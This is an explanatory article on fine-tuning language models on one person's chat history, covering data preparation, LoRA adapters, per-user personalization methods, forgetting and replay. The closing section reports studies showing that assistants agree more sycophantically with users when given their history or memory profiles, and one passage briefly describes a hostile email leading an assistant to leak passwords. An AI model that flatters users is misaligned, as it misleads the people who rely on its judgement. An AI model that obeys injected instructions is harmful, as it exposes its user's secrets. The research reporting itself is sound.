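# Training a model on the long conversation history of a single user

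## What it means to train a model on one person's chat history

A chat history is the stored record of one person's conversations, usually with an AI assistant and sometimes with other people. Training a model on it means continuing the training of an existing language model, using those conversations as examples, until the model's behaviour changes. Some people do this to get software that writes the way they do, some to recreate a chatbot companion that a company has withdrawn, and some to get an assistant they don't have to brief about their work and life. Hobbyists were publishing instructions by 2023, and by 2026 investors were investing large sums in companies that sell the tools.

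### What the record contains

An assistant's log alternates between user turns, the messages the person sent, and assistant turns, the AI model's replies. User turns often include text that the user didn't write. For example, a tenant might paste in an email from her landlord about a late repair, mention that her sister would withhold the rent, and ask for a firm reply. The assistant drafts four paragraphs. She types "shorter", and it drafts two sentences. The exchange contains the landlord's email, the sister's opinion, two letters written by the model, and perhaps thirty words by the tenant. After a few years, the log holds contracts, test results, half-finished code, and many details about colleagues and relatives, who may not know it exists.

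Getting a copy of one's chat history takes little skill. *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch*, an online guide by a ChatGPT user, starts with an export, which anyone can request from the data controls in ChatGPT's settings. The export is a zip archive with the chats in a file called conversations.json. Histories with other people can be just as easy to get. Izzy Miller, who set out to simulate a group of college friends, found that Apple's iMessage stores its messages on a Mac in an ordinary database that the owner can query directly. Email takes more cleaning because messages tend to include signatures and quoted copies of earlier messages, so the same paragraph may appear many times in a raw export.

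### Reading a history and training on it

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Training your own models*, a beginner's guide, describes the model's weights as the billions of adjustable numbers in that function. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. Diehl's *Introduction to Fine-tuning Large Language Models* defines it as training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which adapts what the model can already do. Diehl estimates that adjusting every weight in a model with 7 billion weights, a small model by current standards, takes 160 to 192 gigabytes of graphics memory. Personal projects therefore often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

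The amount of data is rarely the obstacle. Diehl cites the LIMA experiment, in which training on 1,000 high-quality instruction-response pairs brought a 65-billion-parameter model to a level comparable with GPT-3. Many regular users of an assistant have more than 1,000 exchanges on file, though those exchanges weren't selected for quality.

Context is the text a model reads when it answers, including the current conversation and anything the surrounding software adds. Unlike training, reading context doesn't change the model's weights. Memory features, which many people mistake for learning, also work through context. The software stores notes about a user and inserts them into later chats. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* gives two examples: ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes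 notes on users' preferences and feedback.

The tenant would notice the difference between a memory feature and fine-tuning when something went wrong. With a memory feature, the model might read the note "prefers short emails" before drafting her next letter. If the note is wrong, she can delete it, and the next draft will differ. Fine-tuning on her history instead changes the model's weights so that short drafts are more likely, in letters to landlords and perhaps also in a job application where she wanted a longer one. She can't find and delete that preference in the weights, and deleting the chat log afterwards doesn't change them back.

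How-to guides make the choice between training a model on a person's chat history and putting that history in its context sound more settled than it is. *Training your own models* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who paste the same material into every conversation should train it into the model instead. This saves tokens but may reduce accuracy. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who favours training, concedes that models generally use information from fine-tuning less well than the same information in their context. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) describes a small experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on summaries of a week of its author's own first-person video. The model learned basic facts about the author's life but made up names for the people in the footage. The same failure can be expected with chats, because fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce plausible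 statements about a person, and when it answers, it has no record to check them against.

Much of the research on personal histories is about models that read a history as input. Its findings may not apply to models trained on that history, or vice versa.

### Copying the user

To imitate the user, a model has to be trained to predict the user's own messages, with everything else serving as the prompt. Training code can restrict learning to chosen turns. Conversations with an assistant are a poor source for this because they show how someone writes to a machine, and the user's most typical message there may be "shorter". Messages to friends show far more of how a person writes.

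*Replacing my best friends with an LLM trained on 500,000 group chat messages* (Miller, 2023) describes a model trained on seven years of group chat between Miller and five college friends, about 488,000 messages in all. Miller split the chat into separate conversations wherever it had fallen silent for four hours. Each training example named one member as the speaker, listed the others, supplied the recent messages and gave that member's actual next message as the correct answer. Miller trained one model to play everybody, which was cheaper than training a model per friend and, Miller thought, more likely to capture how the group talked. The training started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and took a few hours on four rented graphics processors. Miller then built a copy of the iMessage interface so that the friends could talk to their simulated selves.

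Miller reports that the model reproduced everyone's voice. It also learned who was dating whom, what each friend liked to do and the name of their college landlord. Miller had considered adding a searchable store of facts but found it unnecessary. These facts matter more than the jokes because nothing in the training examples marked biographical details as something to learn. The model learned them along with the style because information such as who is dating whom helps it predict the next message.

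The evidence is one enthusiastic user's account, with no count of how often the model got such facts wrong. Miller also noticed that the simulated friends were more outrageous than the real ones and suspected that the training process was the cause. But the instruction in Miller's sample training example told the model to curse, say inappropriate things and be extremely rude, so the exaggeration may come as much from the prompt as from the chat.

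### Bringing back an assistant

To reproduce the assistant instead of the user, a model is trained to predict the assistant's turns, with the user's messages as context. Demand for this became visible when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, because some users had come to regard a long-running persona on that model as a companion. They could not get the model's weights, but they could get the text it had written to them.

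*How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* is a guide by a user whose companion was named Luca. After the retirement, the user exported the chats and trained Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, on 16,050 conversations. The resulting model runs on a home computer. The user writes that Luca "came back 100%".

That verdict comes from the person who missed the companion, and nobody compared the old and new replies blind. It may still be an honest report of how the new model feels to talk to. Tone is the easiest thing for a model to learn from such a log, because every reply is an example of it. But 16,050 conversations with one person are a narrow sample of what GPT-4o could do. On subjects they never covered, the new model will answer mostly from Gemma's earlier training, in something like Luca's voice. Some of the old persona may also have depended on stored notes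 and custom instructions that GPT-4o read before each reply, which a transcript of the replies alone would omit.

A faithful copy also keeps the assistant's faults. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needed correction or a qualification, matters especially here. If the assistant had told the tenant that withholding rent was a fine idea, a trainer who wanted a faithful copy would have reason to keep that reply because it is how the assistant talked, while a trainer who wanted to help her would remove it.

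### Serving the user better

An assistant that serves its user well shouldn't write like the user, or necessarily like the old assistant, which makes it harder to choose training data. In the tenant's exchange, she rejected the first draft and apparently accepted the second, although she may just have stopped asking. The useful information is in the change from one draft to the other, which a trainer has to interpret using her one-word complaint. Corrections, edited drafts and direct answers about preferences are more useful for this purpose than a large volume of ordinary chat.

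*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) makes the fullest argument for training on all available data about one person, including emails, chat logs and past sessions. It proposes a model that learns from this data until it can predict what the person would say and can plan and judge by their values. The model imitates the user in order to work for them. The user decides what is worth doing, and copies of the model do it. The model would keep training as the user works, adjusting its weights with each new exchange, a technique known as dynamic evaluation.

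Simpler ways to personalize a model already exist, but they have limits. Gwern thinks memory notes hold simple facts, such as the city where a user lives, and reveal little about how the user judges things. The raw history can be put into the model's context window, which is the maximum text it can read at once. Context windows now reach millions of tokens, but a lifetime of email, books and calendar entries is larger. Software that searches the archive for relevant passages helps only if the right thing to search for is known beforehand.

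Gwern also thinks a bigger context window would not solve the problem. On this view, a model mostly uses the examples in its context to recognize which familiar kind of problem it is facing, then applies a solution it learned in its original training. If that training covered nothing like this person's way of thinking, more examples add little. For example, Gwern says that putting 100,000 tokens of Gwern's own prose in the context will not get a chatbot to write like Gwern. This is weak evidence for a general limit on context, because it is one writer's judgement of style and Gwern partly blames the later training that gives chatbots their uniform manner.

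The argument from corrections is stronger. When a user corrects a model with fixed weights, the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless it is saved in a note, and each note takes up context and can be misapplied. If corrections changed the weights, the model could avoid repeating the error, and the benefits of the user's effort would accumulate. Gwern also speculates about a security benefit. A general-purpose assistant will follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches its context, so a hostile email can get it to send out passwords. A model with one person's values in its weights might treat such an email as text to evaluate rather than an order.

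Gwern names several difficulties. The first is that models make poorer use of information they learned in training. Gwern's explanation is that fine-tuning tends to give the model only one way to retrieve a fact, so a question in different words fails to retrieve it. The remedy would be to expand the data before training with paraphrases, questions and answers, and commentary on what a given message meant. Training on one person's text can also weaken a model's other abilities. Gwern considers this largely solved by mixing general training examples, called replay data, in with the personal ones, at an added cost of perhaps 5%.

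A more serious concession is that a passive log soon stops revealing anything new about the person, because daily life is predictable and people seldom face strange choices or explain their preferences at length. Gwern therefore proposes having the model ask its user pointed questions and training it on the answers. That should help where the model's predictions are uncertain. But a mistake that the user makes every time looks the same as a preference in the log, so it creates no such uncertainty.

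There are no results on this yet. In mid-2026 Gwern was exploring a first prototype using a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters and about a gigabyte of text, including more than a million of Gwern's own chat-room messages. Few people have an archive like that. Gwern expects a working system to cost more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices.

Commercial work has started with business customers. River AI, which Igor Babuschkin founded after co-founding Elon Musk's company xAI, announced on August 11, 2026 that it had raised $1.1 billion. According to Reuters' *Temasek, Nvidia, others back xAI co-founder's startup River AI in $1.1b round*, the company is betting that businesses will move from general-purpose models to their own customized ones, built on models with downloadable weights. Babuschkin said people should feel that an AI model is on their side and not on the side of the lab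 behind it. So far, River sells access to adapter training and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on open models, as The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models* reports, while hardware that would keep a personal AI close to its user is still under development. A company's pooled records also differ from one person's chats, and the investment is not evidence that training on a single person's history works.

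First Person Labs focuses more directly on individual users. Hornstein reports that the startup, which was seven months old when it emerged from stealth, believes models can become more personalized than the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude Code make them. That could mean keeping better notes about the user or training new weights, which have quite different consequences for the user.

### What a model can absorb

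Training does not sort what a user meant to pass on from the rest of the file. From a long history a model can absorb:

- the user's voice, down to message length and running jokes;
- the old assistant's manner, including its stock phrases and its errors;
- facts about the user's life, some of them out of date;
- agreement that grew out of co-adaptation, the mutual adjustment of a user and an assistant over many conversations;
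- blind spots: things the user never asks about, gets wrong or ignores, so that the history holds no good example of them;
- exact passages of text, which the model can later reproduce (memorization);
- looser contextual privacy, the judgment of whether a piece of information may pass to a given recipient in a given situation;
- details about third parties, the people in the history who did not agree to the training.

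## How a conversation log is turned into changes in the model

Before training can start, the trainer has to split the exported log into examples and mark the passages that the model should learn to write. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make those passages more probable. The marking matters most, because it determines whether the model learns to imitate the user or to act as the user's assistant.

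### From export to training examples

A training example is a stretch of text short enough for the model to process at once. Messages between friends must first be grouped into sessions. In *I Fine-Tuned an LLM With My Telegram Chat History*, Alex (2024) describes turning five years of Telegram messages into 15,789 sessions from 466 chats, with an average of 8.51 messages per session. People on Telegram often send several short messages in a row, and Alex kept each run together as one turn so the model could learn the habit. Alex trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

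An assistant's log is already divided into conversations, but some are too long to fit in one training example, and a careless cut can remove context that a response depends on. Suppose an example begins at the tenant's message "shorter" and omits everything before it. The target response is still the two-sentence letter about the late repair, so training pushes the model to produce details that nothing in the example supports.

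Repeated text is another problem, since a paragraph that appears twenty times in the log counts twenty times in training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started with 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, and had 384,336 left after removing near-duplicates. They also put all of each user's conversations in either the training data or the test data, so they tested the model only on users it hadn't been trained on. That isn't possible with a single user, but the trainer can hold back whole conversations for testing, preferably the most recent ones. If a letter to the landlord is in the training data and a near-identical follow-up is in the test data, the model will look better than it is.

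Each conversation contains several replies to learn from. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) describes running the model either once per turn or once over the whole conversation to train on all the assistant's replies together. The single run takes less compute and works for ordinary chats. It is harder to use with models that write out their reasoning before answering. That reasoning is usually discarded once the reply is finished, so training should also leave it out of the context for later turns.

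### Choosing which turns count

During training the model reads an example from left to right and assigns a probability to each next token. The loss is a single number for how badly it predicted the tokens that count:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The mask mⱼ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. A counted token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 1%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training on open instruction datasets, uses this loss with the mask set to 1 only on the assistant's tokens.

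A masked token adds nothing to the loss, but the model still takes it as input. If the user's message "shorter" is masked, training can therefore teach the model to respond with a brief letter without teaching it to write "shorter" itself.

| Turns that count | What the model learns to write | In the tenant's exchange |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | The person's messages | Her request, "shorter", and the landlord's email she pasted in |
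| Assistant turns | Replies to this person | Both drafts, including the one she rejected |
| All turns | Both sides of the conversation | Everything |
| Final turn only | The last reply in each example | The two-sentence letter |

Training a model to predict the user's turns produces a simulator of that person. Naous and colleagues did this for many users at once, training Meta's Llama 3 8B on conversations from ChatGPT users in 192 countries. For each example, the model received a short statement of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and learned to predict the user's next message. They also added a special token to mark where the real user had stopped, because chatbots asked to play a user tend to continue after a person would have left.

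They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On user messages from a dataset not used in training, their model scored 7.42, while the ordinary assistant version of Llama 3 8B scored 36.29. Starting from the raw model also worked better than starting from an assistant-trained one, and models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. These results are pooled across users, but the reason for them probably applies to one person too. Assistant training teaches a model to write complete, well-organized text, and users don't write that way.

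Computing the loss only on the assistant turns still produces an assistant strongly shaped by the user, because every reply in the log answers something they asked. The model also inherits the old assistant's habits, including flattery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends excluding prompts from the loss in ordinary instruction training, on the grounds that learning to predict them wastes training effort and can lead the model to memorize them.

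With this mask, the tenant's rejected four-paragraph draft contributes far more to the loss than the two sentences she accepted, because the loss is a sum over tokens. The loss has no term for her complaint. Counting only the final turn avoids this problem but discards many good replies from earlier in the conversation. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), which studies dialogue between characters with set personas, uses the final-turn loss for all its fine-tuned models and keeps the biographies and earlier dialogue as context.

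Alex calculated the training loss on every speaker's messages, leaving out only the labels that mark who speaks next. The model could therefore play Alex's friends as well as Alex. Alex later suspected that calculating the loss on only one person's messages might have been more effective.

Whole turns are too coarse a unit for some logs, because a user's turn can include text that someone else wrote. If a tenant pastes in an email from her landlord, and a model is trained on all her turns to copy her voice, the email is treated as her writing. A careful trainer would find the pasted passages and mask them separately.

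### The low-rank update

Once the loss is defined, the optimizer adjusts each trainable number slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, and repeats this for one small batch of examples after another. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adjusts far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the model.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

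W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the original matrix's 16.8 million. In general, a rank-r update to a d by k matrix needs r(d + k) numbers.

Matrix A reduces the 4,096 values that enter this part of the model to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter therefore adds a mixture of 16 fixed patterns to the output. A rank higher than 16 allows a more complicated change. B normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

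A model contains many such matrices, and an adapter's size depends on its rank and on how many matrices it covers. For personal adapters on 7-billion-parameter models, *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.19 million trained numbers per user in its comparison setup, while *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 168 million in its own setup, at rank 64.

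After training, the trainer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + BA once and saving a complete new model. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but every user then needs a full-size copy. The trainer can instead store the adapter as a separate file and load it when that user logs in. Deleting the file undoes all of the personal training.

One person can afford this kind of training. Alex spent about $2 renting a consumer graphics card for five and a half hours to train a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Full fine-tuning took 20 minutes on eight data-centre processors and cost about $3. Alex thought the fully fine-tuned model wrote better Russian but didn't find it significantly better overall. Both models captured how people wrote and what each pair of friends usually talked about, but they lost track of the conversation. Neither had access to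 Alex's calendar, so they had no basis for answering questions about weekend plans. Alex admits to picking the more interesting samples, because many of the models' replies, like many real ones, were just "busy" or "ok".

### One adapter per user, and cheaper substitutes

A company with millions of users can't tune a model by hand for each one. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) divides adapter methods into those that train one adapter on all users' data and those that give each user their own. A shared adapter fits each user less closely and usually requires users to give their data to the provider.

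The best-known method of the second kind is OPPU, from 2024. The name stands for One PEFT Per User, where PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) covers LoRA and similar add-ons. As Li and colleagues describe it, OPPU has two stages. The first trains an adapter on all users' data together, so that the model learns the task, such as writing headlines. The second freezes that adapter and trains another on one person's history. Leaving out two scaling constants, the result is

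W′ = W + BA + BᵤAᵤ

where the subscript u marks the matrices that belong to one user. Someone training on their own log at home has no pooled data for the first stage and relies on the assistant training the model came with.

Much of what adapters trained separately for each user contain appears to be the same across users. Sui and colleagues compared OPPU adapters trained for different users and found that 32 shared directions, 0.8% of the available dimensions, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of held-out users. Random directions accounted for 0.78%.

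PLUME, the method of Li and colleagues, trains A and B once for all users and places a small square matrix Cᵤ between them, giving BCᵤA. The shared matrices supply a set of possible changes, and Cᵤ determines how they are combined for each user. At rank 64, Cᵤ holds 4,096 numbers, while a private adapter for the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would hold 524,288. PLUME also gives each user a thin private adapter for changes the shared matrices can't express. In total, it uses 11.4 million numbers per user, 6.8% of OPPU's total. It closely matched OPPU on paper abstracts and product reviews but did worse on news headlines.

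*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the square matrix with a single list of numbers. An encoder infers this list from a few of the user's interactions, without any training for that user. LINEUP (Sui and colleagues) trains only eight numbers per user. It also chooses among shared components based on the user's history and current request, so the eight numbers account for only part of the personalization.

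A different approach uses one network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the adapter for another. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces one named Profile-to-PEFT. A language model summarizes the user's history, and a search adds the past items most relevant to the current request. An embedding model converts this text into a list of numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into A and B matrices for each layer. To train the hypernetwork, the researchers generated adapters from users' earlier history and measured the loss on what those users did next. Once trained, it produces an adapter for a new user about 33 times faster than OPPU.

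On average it also scored higher than OPPU, with 58.0% accuracy on classification tasks against 56.8%. This is a little surprising, because OPPU trains directly on the user's data. Most of these users had short histories, and the hypernetwork probably did better because it could draw on what it had learned from other people. However, OPPU was clearly better at predicting the star ratings a user would give to products.

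The savings depend on having many other users to learn from, and on the new user resembling them. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* that their hypernetwork would serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, and that such a user would need ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who trains a model because general assistants don't understand them may well be such a user.

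### What training gains over reading the history

Augenstein and colleagues ran one of the more informative comparisons, using rank-4 adapters on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model small enough for a phone. The model had to write an Amazon review as a particular customer would, given the product description, the star rating and the customer's short summary. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated review shares with the real one.

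| Setup | Mean ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 23.12 |
| One adapter shared by all users | 33.06 |
| Shared adapter trained to use the user's past reviews as context | 32.57 |
| Adapter fine-tuned for each user | 33.27 |
| Adapter generated from the user's past reviews | 34.08 |
| Adapter generated from another user's past reviews | 31.93 |

The best setup scored 10.96 points higher than the model with no adapter. The shared adapter, trained without these customers' data, accounts for 9.94 of those points, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from learning what Amazon reviews are generally like. Fine-tuning for each user added 0.21 points. Without the shared adapter for comparison, a before-and-after test would have made the entire gain look like the result of personalization.

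The part of the gain that comes from personalization is small but real. When the researchers generated adapters from the wrong customer's reviews, the score fell below that of the shared adapter. The experiment was also a weak test of fine-tuning, since it used only eight past reviews per user and two training steps. Thousands of exchanges with an assistant might add a good deal more, though this experiment doesn't show how much.

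The proportion also varies by task. Sui and colleagues report that an untrained model correctly predicted which tag a user would give a film 3% of the time, compared with 47% for a shared adapter and 62% for OPPU's private adapters. About a quarter of the gain came from the private adapters, which makes sense because people tag films in their own ways. Adding retrieved history to the shared adapter's prompt gave 55%, less than the private adapters. Retrieval did better than private adapters at sorting news articles into categories, 82% to 80%.

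Tan and colleagues compared OPPU with putting the user's full history in the prompt. Using the full history did slightly better on average in both classification and text generation, but it took 462 milliseconds per request, compared with 36 for OPPU. The benchmarks consist of data such as reviews, film tags, headlines and tweets, and none of them is a log of one person talking to an assistant.

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, came closer to the single-person case. They collected Google search histories from volunteers in Germany, downloaded the pages the volunteers had visited, and trained a separate adapter for each of 150 participants on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They then tested whether each adapter fit that person's text and whether it answered as that person would.

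On pages held back from training, each adapter predicted its owner's reading better than it predicted other participants' reading, by 0.107 nats per token. A nat is the unit of the loss given above, and a difference of this size means the model gave the correct next token about 11% more probability on average.

The researchers also compared the model's answers on a 36-question general knowledge test with those the participants had given. Under the main scoring method, the adapters did not make the model agree with the participants more often. The model became more likely to pick correct answers, but when a participant had answered wrong, it became less likely to pick the same wrong answer. Retrieving passages from the participant's pages did not help either.

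One explanation the researchers offer is that people don't retain everything they look at. This also applies to chat logs, because the assistant writes most of the words and the user may only skim them. An adapter can learn from a three-page explanation of tenancy law that the user never finished reading. Still, the model was tiny and the test covered general knowledge, so the study doesn't rule out that a larger model trained on a person's own messages would predict their answers better.

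Giving a model the history as context has also become a stronger alternative to training on it. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) tested models that read a synthetic user's history and then chose the most suitable of four replies to a request. The histories averaged 157,000 characters. When a search selected only the sentences most similar to the request, about 5% of the text, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4%, the same as with the full history. GPT-5.6-terra scored 40.6% with the selected sentences and 43.3% with the full history. Given only the passage that contained the relevant preference, about 1% of the text, both models scored 15.6 points higher than with the full history.

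That experiment changed no weights, and its 180 multiple-choice questions about invented people are limited evidence. But it does show that the full history is the wrong baseline for a trained model, since a well-chosen extract can do much better. The result doesn't justify discarding 95% of a log before training, because the relevant 5% is different for each request and a trainer has to choose before the requests arrive.

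When a user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it, the search tended to extract the preference but miss the retraction, and accuracy was 16.7 points lower than with the full history. Fine-tuning would not obviously fix this, because it raises the probability of both the preference and the retraction.

These results favour storing in the weights what recurs in nearly every exchange, such as tone, length and the format of a familiar task. They also favour using the weights to save time on each request. Facts that matter occasionally, or that change, are better kept in a store that the model can search. The two methods can also be combined, as Li and colleagues do by giving their personal adapters retrieved examples from the user's history in both training and use.

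### Overfitting, forgetting and replay

A personal log is much smaller than the data used to train the original model, and training on it for too long causes overfitting. The model keeps improving on the conversations it has already seen but gets worse on new ones from the same person. A severely overfitted model reproduces passages from the log word for word. The usual way to prevent overfitting is to measure the loss on held-back conversations at intervals and stop training when it no longer falls, as Wigbels and colleagues did for each participant. A smaller adapter also helps. Li and colleagues found that their scores on abstracts peaked when the private part of the adapter had rank 4 and declined at higher ranks.

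Training on one user's conversations can also make the model forget other abilities, because the weights that store the user's habits also support everything else the model does. Testing the model on conversations held out from the user's log may not reveal this, since the damage may affect tasks the user rarely asks for.

The clearest measurements come from an experiment on company documents. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes an attempt to turn Qwen3-8B into an assistant that knew the company's internal files. Before training, the model answered 18% of questions about the company correctly and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. Training on the documents alone raised its score on the company questions to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score to 45%.

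Replay data is the standard remedy. The researchers took general-purpose prompts from a public dataset, had the original Qwen3-8B answer them, and mixed these answers in with the documents. The model's own answers preserved its behaviour better than answers from a larger model in the same family. With 70% documents and 30% replay, the model scored 36% on company questions and 79% on instructions. No mixture restored the instruction score to the full 85%. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either, since the adapter learned less about the company and the model still forgot.

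These numbers are hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that replay has largely solved the problem for about 5% extra cost. Thinking Machines needed a much larger share of replay to keep most, but not all, of the model's behaviour. Gwern has larger models and a different kind of text in mind. But a hobbyist fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter chat model is closer to the Thinking Machines experiment, so a small share of general examples may not be enough.

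What did restore the behaviour was a second round of training, by the method in the title. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match another (the teacher). Here the student was the model trained on the mixture and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The student wrote its own answers to general prompts, and the teacher assigned a probability to every token in them. Training then reduced the average of

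log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

over the tokens the student had written. This quantity is large when the student confidently writes something the teacher would have thought unlikely. The method is "on-policy" because the student practises on its own answers, including its own mistakes, and gets a correction at each token.

Afterwards the model scored 83% on instructions and 41% on company questions. It had recovered nearly all its earlier behaviour and, if anything, answered more company questions, although this round of training used none of the documents.

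This is encouraging for someone training on a chat history, but it may not hold for personal style. The experiment measured whether company knowledge survived, and knowledge doesn't conflict with following instructions, while a personal style might. If the teacher is the original assistant, with its original manner, the second round could remove some of the voice or brevity learned in the first. Anyone using the method on a personal model would have to check for that.

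### Updating as the log grows

The methods so far assume a single training run on a finished log, but the user keeps talking. Dynamic evaluation, which Gwern proposes for personal models, trains the model continuously instead. The model predicts the next piece of text, the software compares the prediction with what the person wrote, and the optimizer makes a small update to the model before the next piece arrives. If the tenant starts signing her letters differently in March, the model can adapt within a few letters. It can also adapt to how she writes during a bad week, and small losses of general ability accumulate with no natural point at which to check for them.

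Thinking Machines suggest instead alternating between training on new material and distilling from the earlier model to recover what was lost. They demonstrated one cycle. Whether a personal model would still work well after fifty cycles is an open question.

One shortcut is to let the model teach itself. The teacher is the model with the user's history in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student is trained to answer as though it had read the history. Augenstein and colleagues used a version of this to train their hypernetwork, and it helped. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that it can damage models that reason at length before answering. In those tests the teacher had privileged information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and across five reasoning models the students' accuracy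 on competition problems fell by up to 17% in relative terms. A user's history is a different kind of privileged information and may do less harm, but until somebody tests this, a trainer who uses the shortcut on a reasoning model should measure its reasoning before and after.

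## Why assistants agree more with a user they have a history with

Even before training, a user's chat history usually contains more agreement than it should. The assistant wrote many of its replies with earlier messages or stored notes about the user in its context, and most models researchers have tested agree more under those conditions. The user also decides which chats to continue and keep, and may favour the agreeable ones.

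The experiments below changed only what a model read before it replied. They help explain how agreement builds up in a conversation log, but they are weak evidence about how a model trained on that log would behave.

### Warranted agreement and two kinds of sycophancy

An assistant is sometimes correct to agree with a user, as when the tenant writes that her landlord is two months late with a repair and he is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) uses "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, where the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted the user's claim.

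To apply that definition, a grader has to assess the user's claim as well as the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as the grader. It first labels the claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a personal experience nobody can check, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Endorsing a refuted claim or leaving out a needed correction counts as a failure, but endorsing a valid claim doesn't. The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

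Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is giving overly agreeable or flattering replies that protect the user's self-image. If a tenant asks whether she was wrong to shout at her landlord, "No, you stood up for yourself" may be an example. Perspective sycophancy is excessively mirroring the user's viewpoint. If she asks for an explanation of rent control, giving her the version a tenants' campaign would write could be an example, even though it doesn't flatter her or endorse anything she said.

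Perspective sycophancy is harder to find in a log, because every sentence in such a reply can be true. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much mirroring is excessive is also partly a value judgment.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues used real histories, as few other studies have. They asked US college students to send their everyday queries to a study chatbot for two weeks, and analysed the 38 who completed the study and passed attention checks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each person's messages in one continuous conversation. Participants averaged 90 queries spread over ten different days, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

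To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum's users had decided that the poster behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with a version of "Was I wrong?"

Five models answered with no context, with a participant's whole conversation, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the participant that a model had extracted from the conversation. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

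| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

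In three of the five models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the conversation it came from. Part of the difference may be due to an instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile but not with the raw conversation. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. They couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which combine notes and instructions in ways that companies don't publish.

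Some of the increase did not depend on the user. When the researchers substituted unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. For the first two models, that is close to the effect of the participants' real conversations. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, so the researchers excluded 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the artificial ones.

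In the no-context column, even the least sycophantic model found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers, on questions where the forum had found fault every time. A log would therefore contain a good deal of undeserved agreement even if the history had no effect, as was the case with GPT 5.1.

In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on US political topics such as immigration and taxes. Participants saw one explanation written with their conversation as context and one without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own views. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings.

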